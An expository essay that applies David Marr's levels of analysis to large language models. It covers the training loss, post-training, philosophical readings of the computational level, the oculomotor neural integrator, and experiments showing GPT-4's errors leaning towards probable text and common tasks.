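# What a Trained Language Model Computes and Why: Training Objective, Learned Function or Task

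## Marr's three levels and the question they raise about language models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every fragment of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Engineers can write down every multiplication and addition the network performs, but experts still disagree about what it is computing, in any sense that would help explain its behaviour. Some call it a text predictor. Others say that it answers questions and writes programs, or that it simulates the people and characters who produce text. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what should count as an answer. A common starting point for deciding what should count is the work of David Marr (1945–1980), a British neuroscientist who wanted to know what it would take to understand how a brain sees.

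Marr (1982), in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of his book *Vision*, reviewed two decades of recordings from single nerve cells. Physiologists had found cells that respond to an edge or, apparently, to a hand, and Marr had shared their excitement. By the early 1970s he had come to think that such findings described the brain without explaining it. If somebody found a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, we would know that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how to construct one from simpler cells. Similarly, finding a hand detector would not enable anyone to program a computer to recognise hands. Marr concluded that researchers also needed to analyse the problem that the cells were solving, separately from describing the cells.

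### The cash register

Marr explained the idea with a supermarket cash register. The most abstract level describes what the device does and why. Marr called this the level of computational theory, and later writers call it the computational level. The register does addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, such as 3 and 4 to 7. This is true whether the shop writes its prices in Arabic numerals, Roman numerals or binary.

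A separate question is why a register adds the prices instead of multiplying them. Marr answered that shoppers and shopkeepers already share some expectations about a fair bill, and that each expectation corresponds to a property of addition.

| What a fair bill requires | Property of addition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with something costs the same as the something | Zero changes nothing | 4 + 0 = 4 |
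| The order in which goods reach the cashier does not matter | Commutativity | 3 + 4 = 4 + 3 |
| Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each pile does not change the total | Associativity | (3 + 4) + 5 = 3 + (4 + 5) |
| Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall | Inverses | 4 + (−4) = 0 |

Multiplication fails the condition in the first row, since an item priced at 4 together with nothing, priced at 0, would come to 0. The four conditions alone do not quite define addition, although Marr called it a mathematical theorem that they do. They are the axioms of a commutative group, and other operations satisfy them too, such as addition on a register that rolls over at 100, so that 60 and 50 make 10. For prices in whole pennies, addition becomes the only possible operation if we also require that swapping an item for a more expensive one raises the bill. With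 that rule added, Marr's form of argument still works. It explains why the machine adds by showing that only addition meets the demands of the job.

The next level down is the choice of a representation for the numbers and an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure for getting from input to output. A cash register might use Arabic numerals and the schoolroom method of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. A notation that makes some properties of a number easy to see tends to hide others. Arabic numerals make it easy to tell whether a number is a power of ten but hard to tell whether it is a power of two, and binary does the opposite. The lowest level is the physical machinery. A child adding on paper may be following the same algorithm as the register, with a brain and a pencil in place of wires and transistors. Marr's other example was a computer made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction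 set, which ran a standard unbeatable algorithm for noughts and crosses.

The levels constrain one another only loosely. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, had made the same point with the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal down into its component frequencies. Someone with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will compute it with one algorithm, and someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a very different one, but the same mathematical theory covers both. This earlier scheme had four levels rather than three, but the top one already had its special role, because the problem to be solved determines the nature of the computation.

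Marr thought this top level was the most important and the most neglected. He wrote that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons is like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. We have to understand aerodynamics before the shapes of feathers and wings make sense. But he never set out systematically what a computational theory must contain, and Shagrir and Bechtel point out in *Marr’s Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* that philosophers have read him in radically different ways.

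### How a language model produces text

Applying Marr's question to a language model requires a few facts about how the model runs. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, then correct "words" to "tokens", which are words or parts of words. Most common English words are single tokens. Words in other languages tend to be split into more tokens. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words but 27 tokens.

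A model's weights, also called parameters, are the adjustable numbers that determine how it transforms an input. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens. When somebody submits a text, the software splits it into tokens, replaces each token with a list of numbers, and passes these lists through the layers of the network. This process, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

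The textbook's toy example uses the text "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words: "all", "the", "your" and "that". Their scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

The forward pass ends with a list of probabilities, and a further step picks a token from it. The program can always take the most likely token, which tends to produce dull and repetitive text, or it can draw at random in proportion to the probabilities, which occasionally produces an odd choice. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it reaches 0.95. The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until a special token marks the end.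 A reply of several hundred tokens therefore takes several hundred forward passes, all using the same weights.

Those weights come from training, and the first and largest part of training is pretraining. The developers collect an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and at each position have the network assign probabilities to the next token. No one needs to label anything, because the document itself supplies the right answer. Jurafsky and Martin give the measure of error, or loss, as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next, averaged over a run of T positions:

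loss = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₜ), with t running from 1 to T

Here w₁, …, wₜ are the tokens so far and wₜ₊₁ is the next one in the document. If the next token is "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss at that position is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it is "that", which the model gave a probability of 0.08, the loss is about 2.53. The loss would be zero if the model gave the right token a probability of 1. An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection of text.

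The formula depends only on the probability the model assigns to the token that came next, not on whether the text is true. If a web page contains an incorrect sum, the model lowers its loss by predicting the incorrect digit.

### From predictor to assistant

*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, uses the prompt "What is 347 × 28?" to show how much skill prediction can demand. If a document contains the question and the start of a worked solution, predicting the rest requires an understanding of long multiplication. 347 × 8 is 2,776, 347 × 20 is 6,940, and the two add up to 9,716. A cash register would reach the same figure if a cashier rang up 28 items at 347 pence each.

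When the question stands alone, what comes next is far less certain. Questions like it appear on worksheets, where the next line is often another question. A base model, which has been trained only to predict text, may therefore continue with "What is 512 × 36?" and more questions like it. That is a reasonable prediction of how the document continues. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, describes a base model as continuing the user's text rather than answering it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce examples from OpenAI's early work with its GPT models. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model produced a request to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. Given "Translate to French: The small dog", it produced a sentence in which the small dog crossed the road.

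Developers turn this predictor into an assistant by post-training, and current methods fall into three groups. One group uses demonstrations, which are instructions and good responses written by people or other models. For example, the multiplication question might appear with "9,716" after it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of their chapter on post-training, stress that this method uses the same next-token loss as before, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen body of text.

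Another method trains the model on preferences. The model generates two responses to a prompt, a person or another model marks the better one, and training makes responses like the preferred one more probable relative to responses like the other. In the older version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a separate reward model on these judgements and then use its scores to adjust the language model. A newer method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs. The preferred response may be wrong. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin adapt from a public dataset, the question is whether ketchup is a smoothie, and the preferred answer includes the claim that all processed foods in bottles are called smoothies in the United States.

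With automatically checked rewards, a program replaces the human judge. It compares the model's final answer with the known one, here 9,716, and gives a reward if they match. This works well for mathematics and for code that can be tested. Developers can also add checkable conditions to ordinary requests, such as a minimum number of sentences or a required keyword.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built on models whose training is open to inspection, applies the three methods in that order: demonstrations, then direct preference optimization, then rewards from a rule-based checker on mathematics problems and on instructions with checkable conditions. Companies that sell models describe a similar process in less detail. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 was pretrained on large and diverse datasets and then received "substantial post-training, with the goal of making it an effective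 assistant".

Throughout, the model still takes in tokens and outputs probabilities, but the standard for scoring its output changes. Training on demonstrations keeps the pretraining loss and changes the text, while training on preferences or checked answers replaces that loss with a different kind of score. Several standards have therefore shaped the same weights by the end of training.

### Four candidate answers

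Suppose that an assistant receives "What is 347 × 28?" and the reply is 9,716. Marr's question is what the system has computed, and why that was the right thing to compute. There are four main candidates for the what:

- It predicts the next token, because low prediction error is what pretraining selected for.
- It computes the mapping from token sequences to next-token probabilities that its finished weights fix, whatever that mapping turns out to be.
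- It multiplies 347 by 28 or, more generally, does the task that its users and developers want done.
- It simulates whoever would be producing the text at that point, which may be the author of a worksheet or a helpful character called the Assistant.

Nobody has to choose among these answers for a cash register. Its designers started with the why (what a fair bill requires), saw what function meets that requirement (addition), and then chose an algorithm and hardware to compute it. The designers' aim, the function the machine computes and the job the shop wants done are the same, at least as long as the machine works.

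The developers of a language model choose its architecture, its training text, the loss and the rewards used in later training. Gradient descent then finds the weights, and no one specifies beforehand which function those weights should compute. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply Marr's scheme to these systems. They say that computer scientists now have creations they do not understand. They begin their analysis with the training objective because, they say, it is the only part that people define explicitly.

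It is not obvious that an objective of that kind belongs at Marr's top level, and the question predates today's language models. Tomaso Poggio, who developed the levels with Marr in the 1970s, observed in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised* (2012) that engineers who know how to make a machine learn to recognise objects, for example, can reproduce that ability without understanding the algorithms or constraints the machine ends up using. He proposed adding learning as a level above computation, and evolution as a level above learning. Two colleagues whose comments he printed had doubts about the new levels. Keith Nishihara suggested that learning has its own computational theory, algorithm and mechanism, which belong beside those of vision rather than above them. Joel Leibo could not see how anyone would give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning.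 If Nishihara is right, "reduce the error in predicting the next token" may be a computational theory of the training process, and researchers would still need to find one for the trained network.

A language model differs most plainly from a cash register when something seems to go wrong. If a register totals 28 items at 347 pence each and displays 9,616, everyone agrees that it should have displayed 9,716, and the shop calls a repairer. A base model that receives "What is 347 × 28?" and produces another quiz question has failed as a calculator, but it may have done very well as a predictor of worksheets. No designer's specification settles whether it was supposed to be a calculator or a predictor.

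## What a computational-level account has to explain

To decide whether a base model should count as a calculator or a predictor, we need to know what a computational-level account is supposed to explain, and Marr's readers disagree about that. Marr wanted to explain both what a system computes and why. Philosophers have interpreted this goal in at least five ways, and "it predicts the next token" could satisfy one interpretation but fall well short of another.

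### Five readings of Marr's top level

Marr's theory of edge detection is convenient for comparing the readings. The eye starts with an array of light intensities, and it has to locate sharp changes in brightness to find the outlines of objects. Marr proposed that early vision blurs the image slightly to remove noise, then takes a second derivative, which measures how quickly the rate of change in brightness is changing. The second derivative passes through zero where brightness changes most steeply, and those zeros mark likely edges.

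On the most common reading, the computational level only states the phenomenon to be explained, which here is that vision turns information about light into information about edges. The explanation starts one level down, with the algorithm. Shagrir and Bechtel attribute this view to William Ramsey, José Luis Bermúdez, Steven Horst and Daniel Dennett, who thought "computational" a misleading name for such a level. Shagrir and Bechtel object that this view gives the top level very little role in explanation, since physiologists already knew that cells in the visual cortex respond to oriented lines before Marr had a computational theory of them.

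Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat the computational and algorithmic levels together as a sketch of a mechanism, an incomplete description that neuroscientists will later fill in with real parts. David Kaplan turned the standard behind this view into a rule that a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to parts or activities of the mechanism, and the dependencies among the variables correspond to causal relations among the parts. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that this view conflates two different jobs, since an algorithm describes what happens inside a system and a computational theory relates the system to its surroundings. Zednik's mechanistic reading, in *Mechanisms in Cognitive Science*, largely avoids the objection because he thinks that explaining a mechanism includes describing the environment it works in.

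A third group identifies the computational level with an idealised competence, an underlying ability rather than what happens on a particular occasion. A speaker's grammar, for example, does not change when the speaker breaks off mid-sentence. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, place Marcello Frixione, Thomas Polger, Terence Horgan and John Tienson in this group, along with Craver's earlier work, and Barton Anderson has an evolutionary variant. Marr himself encouraged this reading. He called Noam Chomsky's grammar a true computational theory because it specifies the correct syntactic analysis of an English sentence and leaves open how anyone arrives at it.

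Frances Egan takes the core of the computational level to be a mathematical function. For edge detection, this is the blur-and-differentiate operation, or Laplacian of a Gaussian, and it is the same function whether the numbers stand for light or for something else. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, Egan (2017) argues that this abstractness is a strength. We already understand functions like addition and integration, so when we recognise one in a brain, we can make sense of inputs and outputs that had looked like a jumble.

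Oron Shagrir thinks this covers only half of what Marr wanted. In *Marr on Computational-Level Theories*, Shagrir (2010) argued that saying why a system computes a function adds to the explanation by tying the function to the environment. Second derivatives help an animal find edges because, in our world, sharp changes in brightness often fall along the boundaries of objects. Shagrir and Bechtel have since developed this reading, and their clearest example comes from the control of eye movements.

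### The eye-movement integrator

When somebody glances to the right, nerve cells in the brainstem fire a brief burst that specifies how fast the eyes should move. After the burst ends, the eye muscles need a steady signal to hold the eyes where they landed, or the eyes will slide back towards the centre. A circuit in the brainstem produces this signal. Its inputs carry eye velocity, whether the movement is a quick jump, the smooth pursuit of a target or a correction for a turn of the head. Its output carries eye position. If E is the position and v is the velocity, the circuit computes

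E(t) = E(0) + ∫ v(s) ds, with s running from 0 to t

Suppose the eyes start straight ahead and a burst drives them right at 300 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second. The circuit adds 15 degrees to its stored position. If a second burst then drives them left at 200 degrees per second for the same length of time, the circuit subtracts 10 degrees and holds the eyes 5 degrees to the right. This operation is integration, so physiologists call the circuit the neural integrator.

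Egan uses the integrator to argue against Kaplan's rule. In Sebastian Seung's model of the circuit, every unit connects to every other, and the network has a continuous line of stable states, one for each position of the eyes. A burst pushes the network off the line, and it settles at a new point on it. Only the state of the whole network represents a position such as "5 degrees to the right"; no cell or smaller group of cells does. The model's most important variable therefore corresponds to no component of the network, yet the model seems to explain how the eyes stay put. Egan reports Kaplan's reply that only some of the variables need to correspond to parts. The example therefore defeats only a strict version of the mechanism reading, which requires every variable to correspond to a part.

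Calling the circuit an integrator describes what it computes but doesn't explain why a brainstem should contain one, since a program that works out how far a car has travelled from its speedometer readings is also an integrator. Bechtel and Shagrir's explanation is that the distance between two successive positions of an eye is the integral of its velocity over the time between them. The circuit's output is therefore related to its input in the same way that the eye's position is related to its velocity, which is why the output can serve as a command for the new position. A circuit that factorised numbers could also be described mathematically, but it would not move the eyes to the right place, so the task determines which function the circuit must compute, as it does for the cash register.

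For the eye, the connecting fact is a truth of calculus, but more often it is a fact about the world that could have been otherwise. To perceive depth, for example, the brain must work out which element in the left eye's image matches which element in the right eye's. If each image contains four similar dots, there are 16 possible pairs, of which only four are correct. Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system looks for a pairing in which no dot has more than one partner and the offset between the two images varies smoothly. These conditions are justified by facts about surfaces rather than by anything in the images. A point on a surface is in only one place at a time, and most surfaces are smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. In a world of spiky objects, a brain could compute the same function flawlessly, but there would be no reason to expect the matches to be correct.

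Marr and Poggio thought that general knowledge of the physical world would supply such facts. Shagrir and Bechtel consider this too optimistic, since finding out what an environment offers can itself take research. For example, David Lee and Paul Reddish studied gannets, seabirds that dive for fish, and showed that the rate at which an image expands gives the time left before impact, which few people would have guessed without research.

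Egan accepts much of this. In her 2017 paper, she writes that a mathematical description needs facts about the normal environment to explain why an animal succeeds. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she calls these facts the ecological component of a theory. She disagrees with Shagrir about whether anything outside a system helps determine which function it computes.

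Shagrir and Bechtel also make a stronger claim, that the brain's activity mirrors the structure of what it represents. *Neural Representations Unobserved* disputes a claim of this kind, arguing that nobody has observed map-like or model-like structures in neural activity at any scale. If that is right, it is a serious problem for mirroring as a general theory of the brain. It would not affect the more modest point that integration works for eye control because position is the integral of velocity.

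### The function computed and the ideal function

Egan cites experiments in which people in complete darkness hold their eyes still for 20 seconds or more. Strictly speaking, the eyes drift. Physiologists usually describe the circuit as a leaky integrator, which slowly loses its stored position:

dE/dt = v − E/τ

Here τ is a time constant, usually estimated at 10 to 70 seconds. If τ is 40 seconds and the eyes are 20 degrees off centre, they drift back at half a degree per second. A perfect integrator has no E/τ term and would hold its position forever.

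Bertolini, Tarnutzer and colleagues (2013), in *Gaze Holding in Healthy Subjects*, found that even the leaky version is too simple. They recorded the eye movements of 20 healthy people in an otherwise dark room. The subjects looked towards a dot that flashed briefly every two seconds while moving slowly up to 40 degrees to either side. Under the equation, the drift should grow in proportion to the angle, but it grew more than twice as steeply beyond 20 degrees as it did within 20 degrees. The team suggests that the brain tunes the circuit for the angles people use most, which makes it perform worse at larger angles.

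The function can also change while the job stays the same. *Monocular eye position specificity in the oculomotor neural integrator* (Okamura, Baker and Hirata, 2011) describes experiments in which altered visual feedback retrained an animal's integrator until it became leaky or unstable, so that the stored eye position decayed or kept growing. The animal still needed its eyes to stay where it had pointed them.

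The function a system computes is thus distinct from the one an ideal solver of its problem would compute. Bechtel and Shagrir use this distinction to separate Marr from much of Bayesian cognitive science, whose practitioners often cite him as a forerunner. Bayesian modellers treat perception or reasoning as drawing conclusions from uncertain evidence. They use probability theory to derive the best possible solution, then compare people's behaviour with it. According to Bechtel and Shagrir, Marr wanted to find the function the brain actually computes, with some idealisation allowed, whereas the Bayesians start with the function it ought to compute and assume that the brain comes close.

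The contrast is not sharp, because Marr did hope for theories showing that what a system computes is "optimal in some sense". But he accepted systems that fall short. A housefly's visual system registers the direction and angular speed of a small moving patch and steers the fly accordingly. This steering would intercept another fly a few inches away, but it also sends the fly after falling leaves and, occasionally, an elephant 100 yards off. Marr said this hardly matters, since the fly has energy to spare. Shagrir and Bechtel likewise require only that the function be grounded in the system's actual surroundings, and they accept rough shortcuts that usually work.

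Similarly, a trained language model can assign different probabilities to a body of text than the best possible predictor of that text would, so evidence about one is not automatically evidence about the other.

### Four tests for a candidate answer

These readings suggest four questions to ask of any proposed computational-level account. No single reading supports all four equally, and someone who rejects a reading may be entitled to drop a question that depends on it.

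| Test | Readings that support it | Readings that can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Does it name a definite mapping? | Mathematical function, idealised competence, environment | Phenomenon, mechanism sketch |
| Does it say why that mapping is appropriate? | Environment, and mathematical function once Egan adds the ecological component | Phenomenon, idealised competence, mechanism sketch (except in Zednik's version) |
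| Does it separate success from error? | Idealised competence, mathematical function, environment, phenomenon | Mechanism sketch |
| Does it predict behaviour not already used to frame it? | Mathematical function, mechanism sketch, environment | Phenomenon, idealised competence |

An example in Shagrir's *On Egan's Conception of Computation* suggests that a definite mapping can be hard to supply, even for a machine that we can take apart. The example is an electrical gate whose output voltage is high if either of its two inputs is high, and low only if both are low. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes OR. If low voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the same gate computes AND. Shagrir imagines the gate helping to control a gripping arm. In one arm, high voltages signal pressure on the left or right of the grip, and OR explains the movement.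 In another, low voltages signal the pressure, and AND explains it.

Since the gate is identical in both cases, Shagrir concludes that something outside it determines which function it computes. Some philosophers, including Piccinini, prefer to say that neither interpretation belongs to the theory of the computation. That reply is awkward for Egan, who needs the mathematical function to be a real feature of the system and not just a convenient description. It also means that even if we know everything about how a system physically works, we may not know which function it computes until we say what its states stand for.

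The test of asking why a mapping is appropriate has the most direct support in Marr's text, but it is also the test we could drop under the most readings. Anyone who thinks the top level only states a phenomenon can stop once they have described the phenomenon clearly. So can anyone who models the computational level on Chomsky's grammar, because a grammar can specify the right analysis of a sentence without explaining why a language should have that grammar. But if we stop there, we cannot tell when the system will stop being useful. For example, we need the facts about smooth surfaces to know that the dot-matching function would fail in a world of spikes.

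Egan argues for separating success from error using the example of a hand that overshoots a cup. The motor system may have miscalculated the vector, the distance and direction, from hand to cup. A list of which neural states caused which others cannot express this error, because it describes only what happened. The mathematical function specifies what should have happened. Egan mentions alcohol as a common cause of such miscalculations, and the integrator provides a supporting example. Bertolini and colleagues note that after drinking or a bad night's sleep, people's eyes begin to drift and jerk back at smaller angles than usual.

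This test can conflict with the demand for a definite mapping. Describing the integrator by the exact curve that Bertolini and colleagues measured, leak included, would capture its behaviour more accurately than saying "it computes the integral of velocity". But an eye that drifted along the curve would then be doing what the description says, so the drift would no longer be a mistake. The more closely a description fits everything a system does, the less of that behaviour can count as an error. To count the drift as an error, we need to compare it with the ideal integral. We have a reason to use that standard, because eyes are more useful when they stay where their owner pointed them.

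A system can also compute its function correctly and still fail, as the fly does when it pursues an elephant. Whether we call that a mistake depends on what we take the system's states to represent, which Egan now thinks is partly up to us. In her view, a frog's nerve cell that responds to small dark moving things can represent flies, food or small dark moving things, depending on what a scientist wants to explain. A frog that snaps at a moving pellet has made a mistake if the cell represents flies or food, but not if it represents small dark moving things. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* disagrees with Egan and argues that what a state represents is a real part of the explanation. On either view, we have to say which standard we are using before we call an output wrong.

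The integrator is a good example of a description that predicted something new. According to *The performance of mind* (Cheron and Cebolla, 2026), recordings from the nerve cells that drive the eye muscles had revealed one signal proportional to velocity, followed by another proportional to position. David Robinson therefore proposed that some network must be integrating the first to produce the second. Physiologists found it about two decades later in the prepositus nucleus, part of the brainstem. Neurons there do integrate their inputs, and the position signal disappears when experimenters inject a drug that blocks one type of receptor.

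Zednik notes that when people's behaviour departs from the Bayesian ideal, modellers often revise their description of the task until the ideal solution fits. Some researchers defend this as an efficient way to find a good formal description. Critics such as Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis regard it as fitting a model after the fact, and the criticism has merit unless the revised description goes on to predict something else. Defenders of a theory of competence can protect it in a similar way, by attributing any awkward result to performance.

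This kind of adjustment is especially tempting with language models. If a model gets a sum wrong, we can always say that it was imitating a writer who is bad at arithmetic. To learn anything from that description, we would have to predict which prompts should produce the bad arithmetic and then try them.

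## The training objective as the answer: predicting the next token

McCoy, Yao and colleagues at Princeton (2023) ran tests of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Embers of Autoregression*. They used the training objective to work out which prompts should cause errors, then tried those prompts. They reported that the models made many of the predicted errors, even on tasks such as counting letters that seem unrelated to predicting the next word. Autoregression means predicting each word from the words before it, and the "embers" are the traces that this training leaves in a model's other behaviour. On their view, a model solving a maths problem is a next-word predictor applied to mathematics.

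### The argument for starting with the objective

The psychologist John Anderson proposed rational analysis, a method that starts from the problem a mind has to solve rather than from its mechanisms. The researcher specifies the goal, the environment and the limits on computation, works out the best behaviour under those conditions, and checks whether people behave that way. The method also suits animals. Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than related jays that depend much less on buried food.

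McCoy and colleagues specify Anderson's three items for a language model. The goal is next-word prediction, the environment is internet text, and the limits are those of a transformer, the type of neural network that current models use.

A language model's developers write its goal down as a formula, whereas a psychologist has to infer what problem human memory developed to solve. So Ku and colleagues start from the formula and reason towards the model's behaviour.

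This advantage applies only partly to the environment, because companies seldom release their training text. McCoy and colleagues therefore had to estimate how common a task is from C4 and the Pile, two public collections of text.

### What the loss rewards

The formula for the loss also tells us what a perfect predictor would do. Let c be the text so far. Let P(w | c) be the true probability that the next token is w, meaning how often w follows c in the kind of text the developers collected, and let Q(w | c) be the probability the model assigns. The expected loss in that context splits into two parts:

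−Σ P(w | c) log Q(w | c) = H + D

H = −Σ P(w | c) log P(w | c)

D = Σ P(w | c) log [P(w | c) / Q(w | c)]

Each sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. H is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the next token is even for someone who knows the true probabilities. The model cannot change H. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. Because log x is never greater than x − 1, D is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P for every token. The ideal solution to the pretraining problem is therefore the true conditional distribution of the text.

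Consider the base model that receives "What is 347 × 28?" on a line by itself. Suppose that 70% of documents containing such a line continue with another question and 30% continue with the answer. Treating these as the only two outcomes, and using natural logarithms, we can compare three models:

| Model | Probability of another question | Probability of the answer | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
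|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.61 |
| Undecided model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| Keen calculator | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 1.03 | 1.64 |

The model that nearly always answers the question would be the most useful as a product, but it has by far the worst loss. So under the training objective, a base model that continues the worksheet has not made a mistake if its probabilities match those of the documents.

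Predicting text accurately can also take a good deal of inference because, as Ku and colleagues point out, it means drawing implicit conclusions about the events that the text describes. Suppose half of all records of coin tosses come from a fair coin and half from a two-headed coin. After three heads in a row, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 8/9 that the coin is two-headed, and so a probability of 17/18 that the next toss will be heads. An ideal predictor has to output 17/18, whether or not anything inside it represents the two kinds of coin.

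We can measure only the sum of H and D. Nobody knows the entropy of web text, so we can't tell from a loss figure how close a model is to the ideal. Changes in the loss are easier to interpret, provided the test text stays the same. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of log-perplexity, another name for the loss, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The entropy of a fixed sample cannot fall, so the whole improvement is a reduction in divergence. OpenAI's base models are therefore approaching the ideal predictor about seven times faster than before, at least on that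 sample.

But averaging hides large differences between contexts. A kind of text that makes up a billionth of the training data gets only a billionth of the weight in the average loss, so a model can be far from the true distribution there while barely raising the average. P is not defined for a context that never occurs in such text. People often give models unusual prompts, and McCoy and colleagues expected to find errors in unusual situations.

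### Why answers lean towards probable text

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers. Each coded message has exactly one correct solution, so decoding it should not depend on how common the decoded sentence is in ordinary English.

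But a predictor looks for the most probable output given the input, and Bayes' rule says that

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right, the likelihood, measures how well a candidate solution fits the coded message. The second, the prior, measures how probable the candidate is as a piece of text. If a network applied the cipher perfectly, the likelihood would be zero for every candidate except the correct one, and the prior would not affect the answer. A network probably doesn't apply the cipher perfectly, so candidates that are nearly correct will also get a little likelihood.

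A little can be enough. One of the test messages decodes to "Because of this, their names were chanted for security reasons", which is grammatical but odd. Changing "chanted" to "changed" makes a much more natural sentence. Suppose that the natural sentence is 10,000 times as probable as the odd one, and that the model gives the correct decoding a likelihood of 0.99 and the near miss a likelihood of only 0.001:

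| Candidate | Likelihood | Prior weight | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "chanted" (correct) | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 | 9% |
| "changed" (near miss) | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 | 91% |

The model has learned the cipher almost perfectly but will still usually give the wrong answer. The correct sentence would be more probable than the near miss only if the likelihood of the near miss were below about one in 10,000. If we reverse the priors, so that the correct sentence is the natural one, the same decoding skill gives it nearly all the probability.

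McCoy and colleagues describe the problem a language model has to solve, and they say in a footnote that their analysis belongs at Marr's computational level. They do not claim that the model stores a likelihood and a prior and multiplies them. The predicted lean towards probable text comes from the objective combined with an imperfect network, since an ideal predictor of correctly decoded messages would never prefer "changed". The analysis therefore depends on Anderson's third item as well as on his first two.

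The same reasoning also implies that a model should do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, because it will estimate the likelihood poorly when it has seen few examples of a task. Unusual inputs should sometimes cause errors too, but less often, because networks generalise fairly well to new examples of a familiar task.

### The experiments on GPT-4

The 2023 study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 11 tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, reversing a list of words and making acronyms. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. The GPT-4 results come from a June 2023 version of the model, so they don't directly show what current models can do.

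To vary the probability of the answer, the team started with 100 sentences from the news site GlobalVoices, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used another language model to replace some of the words with unlikely but grammatical ones, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally they shuffled the words: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Each set supplied correct answers for the same tasks, which meant that the procedure stayed the same and only the probability of the answer changed. Acronyms and counting needed different materials, with common and rare words as the answers for one and common and rare numbers for the other. GPT-4's accuracy was as follows, with the counting figures as Ku and colleagues give them:

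| Task | More probable answer | Less probable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Putting a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translating Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Moving misplaced articles ("a", "an", "the") back | 83% | 2% |
| Joining first letters into an acronym | 76% | 67% |
| Counting letters | 97% (when there are 30) | 17% (when there are 29) |

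Some rows are stronger evidence than others. In the task with misplaced articles, the input and output consist of nearly the same words, so improbable answers came with improbable questions. After further tests, the researchers attributed most of the accuracy gap to the answers. They controlled the counting task more carefully, because larger numbers are both rarer and harder to count to. They picked numbers that appear at least twice as often in web text as a close neighbour, and compared accuracy on each with accuracy on the numbers one or two above and below it. The average size of the number was then the same in both groups, and the models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

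The most persuasive evidence is the content of the errors. The researchers took natural sentences and changed one word in each by a letter or two, turning a bridge "of their own" into a bridge "of their owl" and collaboration with "others" into collaboration with "otters". They then encoded the altered sentences in rot-13. When asked to decode them, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both produced the natural sentence more often than the correct one. With a shift of 10, which GPT-4 could hardly decode at all, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". If a model can barely relate the code to the solution, its output depends on the prior probability of the text, which is high for famous quotations. A general weakness at ciphers would predict that GPT-4 fails in these cases, but not that it produces famous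 quotations.

Task frequency mattered at least as much. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, the one Julius Caesar used, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which seems no harder than a shift of 3. GPT-4 also sorted 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which appears about 150 times less often in C4. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so reversal alone does not explain the lower score on reverse alphabetical order.

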